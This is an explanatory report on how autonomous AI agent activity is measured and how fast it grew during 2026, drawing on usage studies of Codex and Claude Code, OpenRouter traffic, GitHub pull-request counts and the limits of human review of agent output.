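# Growth of autonomous AI agent activity in real deployments

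## What autonomous agent activity is and how it is measured

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by repeatedly using tools. The tools let it run programs, edit files, operate a web browser or send messages. Agents do much of this work on their own between human instructions. The amount of autonomous work matters for AI safety because each action is another chance for something to go wrong. Much of the published evidence comes from two products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both started as coding tools, and people now also use them for documents and other office work.

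If a programmer asks a chatbot how to repair a broken program, the chatbot gives advice that the programmer must apply, whereas an agent makes the repair itself. The distinction is blurry because chatbots can use tools too. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's usage data, found that 60.3% of exchanges in Codex involved at least one external tool in a week of June 2026, compared with 21.9% in ChatGPT. Any count of "agent users" therefore depends on how "agent" is defined.

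### One coding task, step by step

In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a developer tells Claude Code to fix the failing tests in one file of a project. Claude Code is a harness, the program around the model that supplies the tools, handles permissions and records the conversation. It sends the model the instruction and a list of available tools. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of text of roughly three quarters of an English word. Its first output is a request to run the project's tests. That request is a tool call, a single action by the agent.

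The next step depends on the settings. In the manual mode described in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the harness needs the developer's approval before it runs a shell command or edits a file. Once the developer approves, the harness runs the tests, which show three failures, and sends the output back to the model. The model reads two files, which requires no approval. It proposes an edit and then another test run, and the developer must approve each. This time all the tests pass, and the model writes a short closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's product.

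The job took one instruction, five tool calls and three permission requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, the developer would probably have seen none of those requests, because an AI classifier, instead of the developer, checks most of the agent's actions and stops any that look dangerous.

### Turns, sessions and agent-hours

Everything from the developer's instruction to the closing message is one turn. If the developer then asks for a change to the documentation, a second turn begins in the same session. A session is a connected series of turns on one piece of work. In Anthropic's developer documentation, however, each pass through the loop is a turn, so the job above has four. Other researchers call the whole sequence from instruction to closing message a "request".

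Human messages are easy to overcount because harnesses send the model automatic reminders and scheduled prompts under the same label as messages from the user. *TraceDance* (2026), a system for building tests from recorded agent sessions, separated the two. People had written 74.8% of the "user" inputs in its Claude Code sessions, but only 30.8% in sessions of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Counting every such input as a human intervention would greatly overstate how much people supervised OpenClaw.

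Turns also vary enormously in size, so an average alone is misleading. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions of Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers. The table gives the results by percentile. Half of turns fall at or below the median, and 99 of every 100 fall at or below the 99th percentile.

| Per turn | Median | Average | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
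|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 2 | 10.8 | 30 | 113 |
| Time to finish | 38 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 43.9 minutes |

The typical turn lasts well under a minute, but a small number of long turns raise the average to several times that. The sample is the research team's own daily use, so the exact figures may not apply to other users. The skew matters more than these figures, because a report that "agents work for 45 minutes" may describe one turn in a hundred or one in a thousand.

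Time also needs a careful definition. The average session in this sample stayed open for 8.2 hours, but the model and its tools were busy for only about 40 minutes of that, and the agent spent the rest waiting for a person. An agent-hour is one hour during which one agent is running, so three agents working side by side for an hour make three agent-hours. Johnston and colleagues calculate agent-hours by adding up the time between requests and responses. They include gaps of up to 30 minutes, drop longer ones, and count each overlapping turn in full, so one person can accumulate more than 24 agent-hours in a day. They exclude turns that a batch script launched, which is reasonable for a study of how people work but removes some of the least supervised activity from the count.

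### Autonomy belongs to the deployment

A model has no single level of autonomy. In the test-fixing job, the same model doing the same work faced three permission requests under one setting and might face none under another. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, which the model, the user and the product shape together. The model contributes by stopping to ask questions when an instruction is unclear. Users choose their settings and decide when to interrupt, and the product's designers choose the defaults.

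When Anthropic published that study in February 2026, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive terminal sessions in recent versions start in auto mode. A user who never touched the settings could therefore go from approving each action to approving hardly any, even if the model stayed the same.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from capability. It defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. Capability still matters, since few people will leave an agent alone if it keeps failing. But the separation means that no laboratory test of a model can show how much unsupervised work it does in the world, which has to be measured from actual use.

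### Three kinds of evidence

**Product telemetry** is the record that software keeps of its own operation. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) uses telemetry from 121 million model calls in Microsoft 365 products. For each call, the data include the number of tokens, the time and the model's identity, but nothing that the user or the model wrote. Such records are good for counting and timing calls, but they cannot show what the agent was trying to do. They are also patchy. Of the four products in the study, one left its turn counter empty and another logged tool events instead of model calls.

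Outside researchers can also obtain logs, because coding agents save them on the user's machine and some run where others can collect the records. *SWE-chat* (2026) gathered sessions from hundreds of users of eight coding agents, and about 69% of the data came from Claude Code. *AgentLogs* (2026) is much larger, with 28.5 million tool calls by agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, or 45.6 per session. File operations make up 39.9% of the calls and shell commands 37.4%. GitHub's Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the runs, so the dataset mostly covers one product.

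**AI classifiers** provide information that telemetry leaves out. A company has a model answer set questions about a session's transcript, such as what the task was or whether a person was involved, and researchers study the totals without reading the transcripts. Anthropic (2026) uses this method to produce the measures in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its models. The method goes back to *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's system for analysing conversations while protecting privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains that a model describes each conversation without personal details, software groups similar descriptions into clusters and discards the small ones, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private information. Discarding small clusters protects people but also hides rare uses, which may include some of those that matter most for safety.

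Johnston and colleagues had a model label each Codex task with an estimate of how long it would take an experienced person without AI. They checked the estimator on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers and 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. These results suggest the estimates can separate hard tasks from easy ones, but they are weak support for any particular number of hours, especially because contest problems are short and self-contained and much office work is neither.

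Errors can also be biased in one direction. When Anthropic manually checked its classifier, it found that labels of "no human involved" were nearly always correct, but that the classifier sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was. The company therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

**Surveys** are the only one of the three that can reach people who do not use agents, and they can cover every company's products at once. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that regular use of coding agents among the quantitative social scientists it surveyed rose from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October. Product logs could not provide that percentage because they do not include non-users. But surveys are poor at measuring amounts, since few people could say, for example, how many tool calls their agents made last week. Anthropic's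 *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) gets around this by linking survey answers to the same people's usage data, though only for people who already use Anthropic's model, Claude.

### Whole sessions and separate calls

A company's view of agent activity depends heavily on who wrote the harness. Anthropic wrote the one in Claude Code, so it can link a user's requests and follow a job from start to finish. Many businesses build their own agents and use the model through Anthropic's API, the interface by which one program calls another. The loop then runs in the customer's software, and Anthropic receives a stream of requests.

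Bolin's account of Codex helps explain why those requests are hard to link. Each one is "stateless", meaning that the harness resends the entire conversation every time so the server doesn't need to keep any data between calls. This suits customers who do not allow the provider to store their data. However, the provider receives many overlapping snapshots, and Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to assemble them into sessions.

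For API traffic, the company therefore analyses individual tool calls, each with the conversation that led up to it. This method covers thousands of customers but does not measure how long their agents run. A random sample of calls also over-represents long jobs, since a job with 200 calls is 200 times as likely to be sampled as a job with one. The provider also does not know whether a customer's employee reviews the agent's output afterwards. The best evidence on duration and approval therefore comes from the companies' own coding products, which are the deployments that least resemble those in hospitals or banks.

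### From activity to incidents

The expected number of incidents equals exposure multiplied by the rate of incidents per unit of exposure, where exposure is the amount of activity in some stated unit, such as tool calls. If, for illustration, one tool call in a million did serious harm, the 28.5 million calls in *AgentLogs* would produce about 28 incidents. If developers then halved the rate while activity grew fivefold, there would be about 71. Incidents rise whenever activity grows by a larger factor than the rate falls, so a model can be safer per action and still be involved in more accidents. The rate is an average over everything agents do, so it can rise if they move into riskier work. Most actions appear to be reversible for now. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's API, the company's classifier labeled only 0.8%, or about 8,000, as irreversible.

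For activity that no person approves step by step, a convenient measure of exposure is the product of three factors:

**unsupervised agent-hours = users × agent-hours per user × share of those hours without per-action approval**

If 1,000 people each run agents for two hours a day, and 40% of that time passes without per-action approval, the result is 800 unsupervised agent-hours a day. Because the three factors multiply, doubling each of them would raise the total eightfold. "Unsupervised" here means only that no one approves each action. A person may still be watching the screen, ready to interrupt, and a classifier may be blocking dangerous commands.

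Companies' counts of active users and surveys both provide evidence on the first factor. The most direct evidence on agent-hours per user is the runtime that Johnston and colleagues measured in Codex. OpenAI has also compared agent time with human time in its research teams, and the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that those teams had reached 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values OpenAI researchers' usage at the prices outside customers pay. This value tracks hours less closely, since it also rises when agents process more tokens per hour.

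The share of hours worked without approval is the hardest factor to estimate. Anthropic has published how often Claude Code users turn on full auto-approve, from roughly 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% among experienced ones, but this is a share of sessions, not hours. If a quarter of sessions run on auto-approve and each lasts three times as long as the others, they account for half the hours. Data on whether people delegate tasks or work through them with the AI also give indirect evidence of how closely they supervise it. The factors also come from different populations, since Anthropic measured approval in Claude Code and OpenAI measured hours in Codex. Anyone who multiplies the two assumes that both groups of users behave alike.

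## How many people use agents and how much AI traffic and code agents produce

The most detailed public figures on how many people use agents are for OpenAI's Codex. They come from a study by Johnston and colleagues, who all worked for OpenAI when they wrote it, two of them as paid contractors. Johnston and colleagues separate users into three groups: individuals on personal plans, from the free tier up to Pro; organizational users on Business or Enterprise plans; and OpenAI's own staff. The staff can use as much AI as they like and often work on systems close to the ones they are using. Johnston and colleagues do not consider them typical, but think their behaviour may show what agent use will look like elsewhere once it becomes easier to adopt.

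The growth figures by type of user come from a sample of 3% of users, and the figures on the mix of tasks from a sample of 4%. The estimates of task length come from only 0.1% of individual accounts, whose owners had all agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. These estimates don't cover company accounts.

### Codex's share of users and of output

The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026, and it grew fastest outside software development. User counts don't measure how much each person uses Codex, so Johnston and colleagues also measured output tokens, the text that the model writes. The table covers everyone who used either Codex or ChatGPT during a 28-day period ending around June 11.

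| Population | Share of people who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organizational users | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

Fewer than 1% of individual users used Codex, but it produced about a sixth of all individual users' output tokens. The average Codex user therefore generated at least 20 times as many tokens in Codex as the average individual user generated in ChatGPT. In organizations, the ratio is about 10.

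Part of the difference comes from how agents work. A chatbot usually writes one answer to each question, while an agent writes a request for every tool call and often whole files of code, so a single instruction can produce a lot of text. The rest comes from selection, because people who take up Codex tend to be heavy users of AI already. Johnston and colleagues mention both explanations but do not separate their effects, so the table cannot be used to estimate how much more text an ordinary ChatGPT user would generate after switching to Codex.

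In organizational accounts, the average engineer generated 26.8% of their output tokens in Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of all engineers' tokens combined. Among legal staff, the two figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. Heavy users can create this kind of gap. For example, if nine engineers each generate 10,000 tokens in ChatGPT and a tenth generates 900,000 in Codex, the average engineer's Codex share is 10%, but Codex's share of the total is 91%. The average better describes how common agents are in people's work, while the total matters more for exposure. A fairly small group of people accounts for most of that total.

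OpenAI's history suggests that the rest of an organization can catch up with that group quickly. In January 2026, its engineers generated more than half of their tokens in Codex, while use in legal and recruiting was close to zero. Those departments reached about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month. At the time, OpenAI was running training sessions, pushing staff to use Codex and giving them unlimited usage. A law firm paying for its own tokens would probably adopt it more slowly.

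The under-1% figure also leaves out tool use inside ChatGPT, which Johnston and colleagues count as conversation. It measures how many people had adopted one agent by June, and it is already old.

### Newer counts and other products

OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users on June 2. Later counts are much larger but harder to interpret. By mid-July OpenAI had put Codex inside ChatGPT next to ChatGPT Work, an agent for research, files and other office tasks, and was publishing a combined figure for the two products, which rose from 6 million to 9 million in a few days. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 complained in *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) that OpenAI had not explained whether "active" meant daily, weekly or something else, or what counted as use. OpenAI was also resetting usage quotas at each milestone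 and had suspended one of its limits, which gave people a reason to try the products.

In August the head of Codex announced 20 million active users, according to the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). Internal data that CNBC obtained showed about the same number of weekly users, but for OpenAI's coding and office agents combined. Some of the increase from 5 million in June is real growth and some comes from a broader definition, and OpenAI has not published enough to show how much Codex itself grew.

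There seems to be no comparable public count for Claude Code, Cursor or Google's agents, so the best evidence on those products is a survey. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily (*AI Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code was the most common tool, used by 39% of developers at work, up from 18% in January. Codex rose from 3% to 16% over the same months. GitHub Copilot was at 21%, down from 29% a year earlier, and Cursor fell from 18% to 12%. Google's Antigravity stayed at about 6%. The January figures come from a separate JetBrains survey of more than 10,000 developers (2026).

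Market shares also vary widely by country. Claude Code reached 47% of developers in the United States, and Antigravity reached 15% in India, two and a half times its worldwide share. In China, Cursor's share fell from 28% to 16% in about half a year. Global figures could easily mislead a company or government about which agents are running in its own country.

JetBrains sells its own agent, and developers who are interested in new tools may be more willing to answer a long survey about them. The company sets quotas by region and reweights the answers, including by how familiar people are with its products, which should remove some of the bias but probably not all of it. Even if the true weekly figure were 75% instead of 90%, agents would be a normal part of professional programming. They are much less common elsewhere. In Anthropic's survey of quantitative social scientists, 40% were using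 coding agents regularly in October, though this group writes more code at work than most people do.

### Agents' share of AI traffic

OpenRouter is one useful source on how much work agents do, which user counts don't show. The service gives developers and companies access to models from dozens of labs through a single API. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers the year to the end of November 2026, in which the service handled 209 billion requests and 3.13 quadrillion tokens. Each request is one call to a model, so an agent makes many of them in a single job.

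OpenRouter classifies API keys, the credentials that customers' software sends with each call, by how they are used, because it cannot see who is behind a request. Every month it gives each key a score from 0 to 1 based on seven weighted signals, including how often the model calls a tool, the time between requests, the number of turns and the number of tools the software offers the model. OpenRouter labels a key "agentic" if it scores 0.5 or higher, "human" if it scores below 0.25 and "mixed" if it falls in between.

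| October 2026 | Agentic keys | Human keys |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 112 | 6 |
| Requests that used a tool | 80% | 1% |
| Median time between requests | 8.5 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Average tokens per request | 86,200 | about 3,500 |

Some of this contrast follows from how the keys were labelled. Tool use and the time between requests are among the signals that decide the label, so agentic keys were bound to differ from human ones on both. Labelling whole keys also creates errors. If a business runs a chatbot and an agent on the same key, all of that traffic gets one label. The label describes a pattern of requests and doesn't measure unsupervised activity. As OpenRouter points out, a person may be closely supervising an agentic key.

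In December 2025, agentic keys accounted for 19% of the tokens on OpenRouter. They overtook human keys in the first week of February, and by November they accounted for 79% of tokens but only 21% of requests. The share of traffic attributed to agents therefore depends heavily on whether traffic is measured in tokens or requests.

### How re-reading inflates token counts

The two shares differ mainly because agents re-read their own work. As Bolin's description of Codex explained, the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Suppose an agent starts with S tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and each step adds g tokens of new text. Over n steps, the model reads:

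**total input tokens = n × S + g × n(n − 1)/2**

If a job starts with 10,000 tokens of text, and the model rereads the whole conversation at each step and adds 1,000 tokens to it, a 50-step job makes the model read about 1.7 million tokens. The finished conversation contains only 60,000 tokens, so the model reads each one almost 30 times on average. A 100-step job takes about 6 million tokens, 3.4 times as many for twice the steps. Token counts therefore grow faster than the number of actions when jobs get longer.

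OpenRouter's figures fit this account. Input made up 99% of the tokens on agentic keys in October. The average agentic request went from 11 times as long as the average human one in December to 24 times as long in October, so part of the rise from 19% to 79% reflects longer requests. Johnston and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only output tokens, so Codex's 63.3% share among organizational users can't be compared directly with OpenRouter's 79%.

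Spending is a middle measure, because providers cache re-read text and charge much less for it. Agentic keys accounted for about a fifth of spending in December and 54% in November. Requests are a better measure of exposure because they are the closest of these units to actions. OpenRouter processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November. If 79% of them came from agentic keys and the average agentic request was as long as in October, those keys made about 2.3 billion requests that week. At October's rate of tool use, roughly 1.8 billion of those requests involved a tool. These are crude estimates for one platform.

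The 79% is a poor estimate of agents' share of all AI use, because OpenRouter's customers are an unusual group. They are developers and companies that want to switch between models, often to save money. In the week of November 23, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled 78% of the platform's tokens. OpenRouter's data also excludes most people who chat with an AI, since they use apps such as ChatGPT, and the requests that businesses send directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. The direction of change is better evidence, because the classifier remained the same kind of test while the traffic changed greatly within a year.

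### Agents' share of new code

Code is easier to count than most work because so much of it passes through GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub released its annual report on activity there, *Octoverse* (2026), on October 28. The most relevant figures concern pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that the people who run a project can review and then accept or reject.

Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). They started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times the March number. GitHub's totals generally include both public and private projects. The company dates the acceleration to around June and lists better models, better agent tools and the spread of cloud-based agents as possible causes, but doesn't choose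 among them.

If the roughly 18 million agent pull requests in March (a sixth of 110 million) were 17% of that month's total, then about 90 million others showed no sign of an agent. The same calculation gives up to 165 million for September, so pull requests that appear to be started by humans may also have nearly doubled in six months. Some of that increase is probably agent work that GitHub did not recognise, since a developer who has an agent write a change and then submits it by hand may leave no trace of the agent. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that the company treats its count of detected agents as a minimum.

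The 40% is a share of pull requests, not of code. A person may have rewritten most of an agent's first draft before anyone accepted it. However, about 87% of agents' pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of the others. A single pull request can also involve many agent actions. If each of September's 110 million pull requests took one session of the average size in *AgentLogs*, 45.6 tool calls, agents made about 5 billion tool calls to produce them.

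Independent counts are lower. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), a tracker of public projects on GitHub, found signs of an agent in 21% of the pull requests it sampled through October 31. The tracker misses private projects, where companies do most of their work, and can detect only agents that leave a recognisable mark, but it is still useful for comparing products. In the latest full week of data, Claude Code opened about 1.6 million public pull requests, Codex 334,000, Cursor's agents 128,000 and Google's Jules 27,000. GitHub's Copilot agent opened only about 13,000, although it accounts for nearly all of the runs in *AgentLogs*. Studies that rely on the most easily collected records may therefore describe agents that few people use.

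Critical open-source software has changed more slowly. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) examined a million critical open-source repositories (each holding one project's files) and found that the share of pull requests naming an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. GitHub's figure for the whole site was already 17% in March 2026. Maintainers of critical software may be more cautious, or their contributors may be less inclined to credit an agent. Agent activity in these projects still matters because much other software depends on them.

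Developers' own estimates of the agents' share are close to GitHub's 40%, though the match is partly a coincidence because developers estimated a share of code and GitHub's figure is a share of pull requests. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), which uses the same survey as before, the average developer attributed about 47% of the previous month's code entirely to agents, 38% to their own work with some AI help, and 27% to their own work without any. These add up to 112% because developers chose from broad ranges and JetBrains used the midpoint of each. Scaled down to a total of 100%, the agents' share would be about 42%.

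Agent use also varied widely around the average. About 22% of developers had agents write more than 80% of their code, while 23% still wrote most of it by hand. Developers in China, Japan and South Korea were about twice as likely as those in Europe to rely almost entirely on agents. Senior developers did so more often than juniors, which suggests that agents don't mainly serve people who cannot do the work themselves. This may help oversight, since experienced developers are better placed to notice a bad change, but the survey question did not cover whether they look at the changes.

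### More code than finished software

More activity does not mean that people get proportionally more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It combines public GitHub data with records of when each developer used AI tools. Quartz (2026) reports that those records came from inside Microsoft. The study uses a matched event study, which compares a developer's output before and after they start using a tool with the output of similar developers over the same period, so that a general rise in activity is not mistaken for an effect of AI.

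The main measure of activity is the commit, a saved set of changes to a project. Autocomplete tools, which suggest the next few lines as a person types, raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%, so a developer with all three made 2.8 times as many commits as before. Most of the gain came with interactive agents. Autonomous agents added only about 17% to the number of commits developers made with the other two tools.

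The gains shrink as the work gets closer to a finished product. Demirer and colleagues found that the 180% increase in commits went with a 50% increase in the number of projects and a 30% increase in releases, the versions developers publish for others to use. In four large app marketplaces, they found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in overall app use.

Demirer and colleagues argue that people have become the bottleneck. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and prepare it for release, and an agent that writes code faster does little to speed up those steps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and at high values either can replace the other.

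In a standard textbook model, a value of 0.25 limits how much AI alone can raise output. If AI and human effort have equal weight in production and human effort stays fixed, doubling AI effort raises output by 21%. Increasing it tenfold raises output by 26%, and adding more AI beyond that makes no noticeable difference. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption, but with any weights, output eventually stops growing unless people do more or agents take over the steps that people now do.

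These estimates are provisional. Matching cannot rule out that developers adopt an agent just as they are about to start a big project, which would exaggerate the agent's effect on commits. The paper also dates from May 2026, before agents' share of GitHub pull requests rose sharply that summer. Newer agents may have eased the bottleneck, or they may have produced even more code for the same number of people to handle.

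Commits are a better guide to exposure than releases, because an agent that deletes the wrong files or leaks a password does the same harm even if the project never reaches a user. If commits rise by 180% and releases by 30%, there are about twice as many commits per release as before, and the people who would have to check them are already the slowest part of the process.

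## How many hours agents run

Agent hours measure how long agents work, unlike counts of users, tokens or commits. The total for the same working day can vary widely depending on whether it includes waiting time and the hours of agents running in parallel.

### Three ways to count one day

Suppose a programmer keeps three threads open for eight hours, each a separate conversation with its own agent. Each agent works 20% of the time and spends the rest waiting for the programmer. These numbers are invented.

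| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock hours | 8 hours, counted once | 8 | How much of a person's day involves agents? |
| Session hours | 3 threads × 8 hours | 24 | How many open jobs compete for that person's attention? |
| Active agent-hours | 24 hours × 20% | 4.8 | How much did the agents do? |

Active agent-hours are the best of the three measures of exposure, because a waiting agent makes no tool calls. The averages from Zhu and colleagues' sessions imply about 150 tool calls per hour of running time. At that rate, the programmer's agents would make about 720 calls in the day. Applying the same rate to session hours would overstate the total as 3,600.

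Clock hours are better for studying productivity, where the scarce input is the person's time. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) divides the time a task would take without AI by the time a staff member spent on it with AI. It measures the time spent with AI by adding up the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. A window counts once even if the person was using several sessions, so writing to three agents between 10:00 and 10:10 counts as ten minutes. Windows in which the person only read an agent's work are not counted.

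### Running time in Codex

The running times that Johnston and colleagues measured in Codex are close to active agent-hours. They include gaps of up to 30 minutes but not longer ones, and the hours of agents running in parallel are added together. Each turn counts toward the day it began, so a turn that runs from 11 p.m. to 5 a.m. adds six hours to the first day.

The 30-minute rule can overcount or undercount running time. If an agent stops mid-turn and waits 20 minutes for permission to run a command, those 20 minutes appear to count as running time. If it starts a test that produces no output for 45 minutes, that time is excluded even though the agent's work was still in progress. The time between the end of one turn and the person's next message never counts, which removes most of the idle time in the programmer's day above.

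On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of turns in an average day, roughly 28 times the median and equivalent to three agents working around the clock. At 150 tool calls an hour, agents would make about 375 calls a day for the median employee and about 10,700 for one at the 99th percentile.

Codex running time for the heaviest users, those at the 99th percentile of each group, rose by nearly 88% among OpenAI staff between April 7 and June 11. Over the study's sample period, it rose by about 25% among organizational users and about 50% among individual users. Within OpenAI, the heaviest users added the most hours, but running time grew faster in percentage terms for people lower in the distribution. Outside the company, daily running times were much lower, and the median user still ran Codex only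 intermittently.

A company's total agent hours depend on the average per active employee, which can't be calculated from the median and 99th percentile alone. At OpenAI, the top 1% of active employees added at least 0.7 hours a day to that average.

### How many agents people run at once

A person can follow one agent's work as it happens, but following five at once is much harder. Johnston and colleagues recorded the most turns each user had running at the same time during the week before June 11, counting only turns in different threads that overlapped for at least 30 seconds.

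About two thirds of outside users (67.4% of organizational users and 63.9% of individuals) never ran two agents at once, and most of the rest never ran more than two. Among OpenAI staff, only 10.7% stuck to one agent at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point in the week.

A weekly peak is a poor guide to how many agents run in a normal hour. The programmer in the example averages only 0.6 active agents, but if the three agents start and stop independently, all three will be active together for about 20 minutes in a 40-hour week, which is enough to record a peak of three. OpenAI reports that nearly nine in ten of its employees overlapped agents at some point, yet the median employee's turns added up to only 2.5 hours a day. Running many agents at once was common there in June, but for most staff it probably happened in short bursts.

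### Anthropic's six-to-one ratio

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its own workforce, found that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organization, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary from a Korean developer community. The study draws on usage records, surveys, calendars and interviews with 17 employees. Anthropic published only aggregate results, so outsiders can't reproduce them.

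According to PyTorchKR, the ratio counts agent time only from interactive sessions that employees started themselves. This includes time spent generating text and running tools. Subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a job, are counted separately. One instruction that sets ten subagents working for an hour therefore adds at least ten agent-hours, so the ratio can rise without anyone opening more sessions.

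The human hours in the ratio are the number of employees multiplied by 40 hours a week. If Anthropic's staff work 50 hours a week, the ratio falls from 6 to 4.8.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents' working hours passed those of humans in March and reached six times as many by August. These figures are not directly comparable. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, explains that the March figure included both interactive and autonomous agents, while the August figure includes only interactive ones. Interactive agents' hours must therefore have grown more than sixfold relative to human hours since March, and the August ratio would be higher than six if it included autonomous agents.

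Anthropic's six-to-one ratio is also hard to compare with OpenAI's figures. It equals 48 agent-hours per employee in an eight-hour day, while the median in Codex two months earlier was 2.5. Some of that gap comes from comparing an average with a median, and some from Anthropic's separate counting of subagents or from growth over the summer. The ratio for OpenAI's research teams is a closer comparison. The Free Press Journal put it at 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August, and Anthropic's research organization was at about six times that level. The companies use different units, so it is unclear how much of the difference is real.

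### Whether the ratio includes waiting

Agents in Anthropic's interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. If all that waiting counted as work, the six-to-one ratio would mostly reflect how many sessions employees leave open.

According to PyTorchKR's summary, the definition excludes any wait of more than 30 minutes. The summary does not address shorter waits, but the cutoff suggests that at least some of them remain in the total, since a method that removed all waiting would not need a cutoff.

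The ratio of active agent-hours to employee hours lies between about 1.2 and 6. It is 6 if the counted hours include no waiting. If they include as much waiting as the sessions did overall, agents were active for only 20% of them, and the ratio is 1.2. Even at the low end, agents were active for more hours than employees were at work, but any estimate of exposure based on the ratio has a fivefold uncertainty.

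If agents no longer had to stop for answers, the same open sessions could also contain up to five times as much activity, with no new users or threads. It is unclear whether Anthropic would gain much from that. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent uses almost no computing power, so a low share of active time may cost the company very little.

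### More output than people can read

Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck and estimated the shortfall. They converted the tokens that agents wrote in interactive sessions to words, at 0.75 words per token, and assumed that people read 250 words a minute. At that rate, non-technical employees would need about half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Hochstein gives the figures for four groups of departments.

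| Department | Hours needed to read one week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer or researcher who did nothing but read for 40 hours a week would get through less than a tenth of it, and could not read it all even by reading for all 168 hours of the week.

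These figures estimate the time needed to read agents' output, which differs from the time needed to check it. Much of what an agent writes is commands, intermediate reasoning or boilerplate code that nobody needs to read, so the figures are too high in that respect. They are also too low in places, because checking a contract clause or a change to security code takes far longer than reading ordinary prose. For finance or legal staff, these two errors could cancel out or leave a manageable amount of work. For engineers, the estimated reading time exceeds the time available by so much that most agent output must go unread under any reasonable assumption.

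Customers have a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, found that the agent wrote an average of 2,400 words per instruction, which takes nearly ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Experts in the task's subject, who are best able to judge the output, got about 3,200 words per instruction, while novices got about 600.

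Agents make it hard to decide what to read first. In an interview for the workforce study, one engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a cut finger. Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about system failures, connects this to older research on automation, which held that a machine needs some model of what its human partners are doing to interrupt them sensibly. If every request looks equally urgent, a person with eight agents has to guess which one is about to do something harmful.

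Employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", which includes writing reusable instructions, building dashboards and planning jobs for other agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%. This estimate is rough because an automated classifier produced it from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. Infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%. Some meta-work places an agent between the person and the output, for example to review another agent's work or sort other agents' requests. This saves attention, but the person also sees less of what happened.

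The study found no sign that agents' code was worse. According to PyTorchKR, it compared agents' code with code the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Deletion and reversal rates did not differ. This careful comparison is evidence against the idea that unread output is mostly bad. However, people must notice a mistake before they delete or reverse it, so if they check agents' code less closely, its errors may survive longer. These rates are also a poor measure of rare, serious harm, such as an agent exposing customer data during an otherwise successful job.

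### Thirty thousand agents at once

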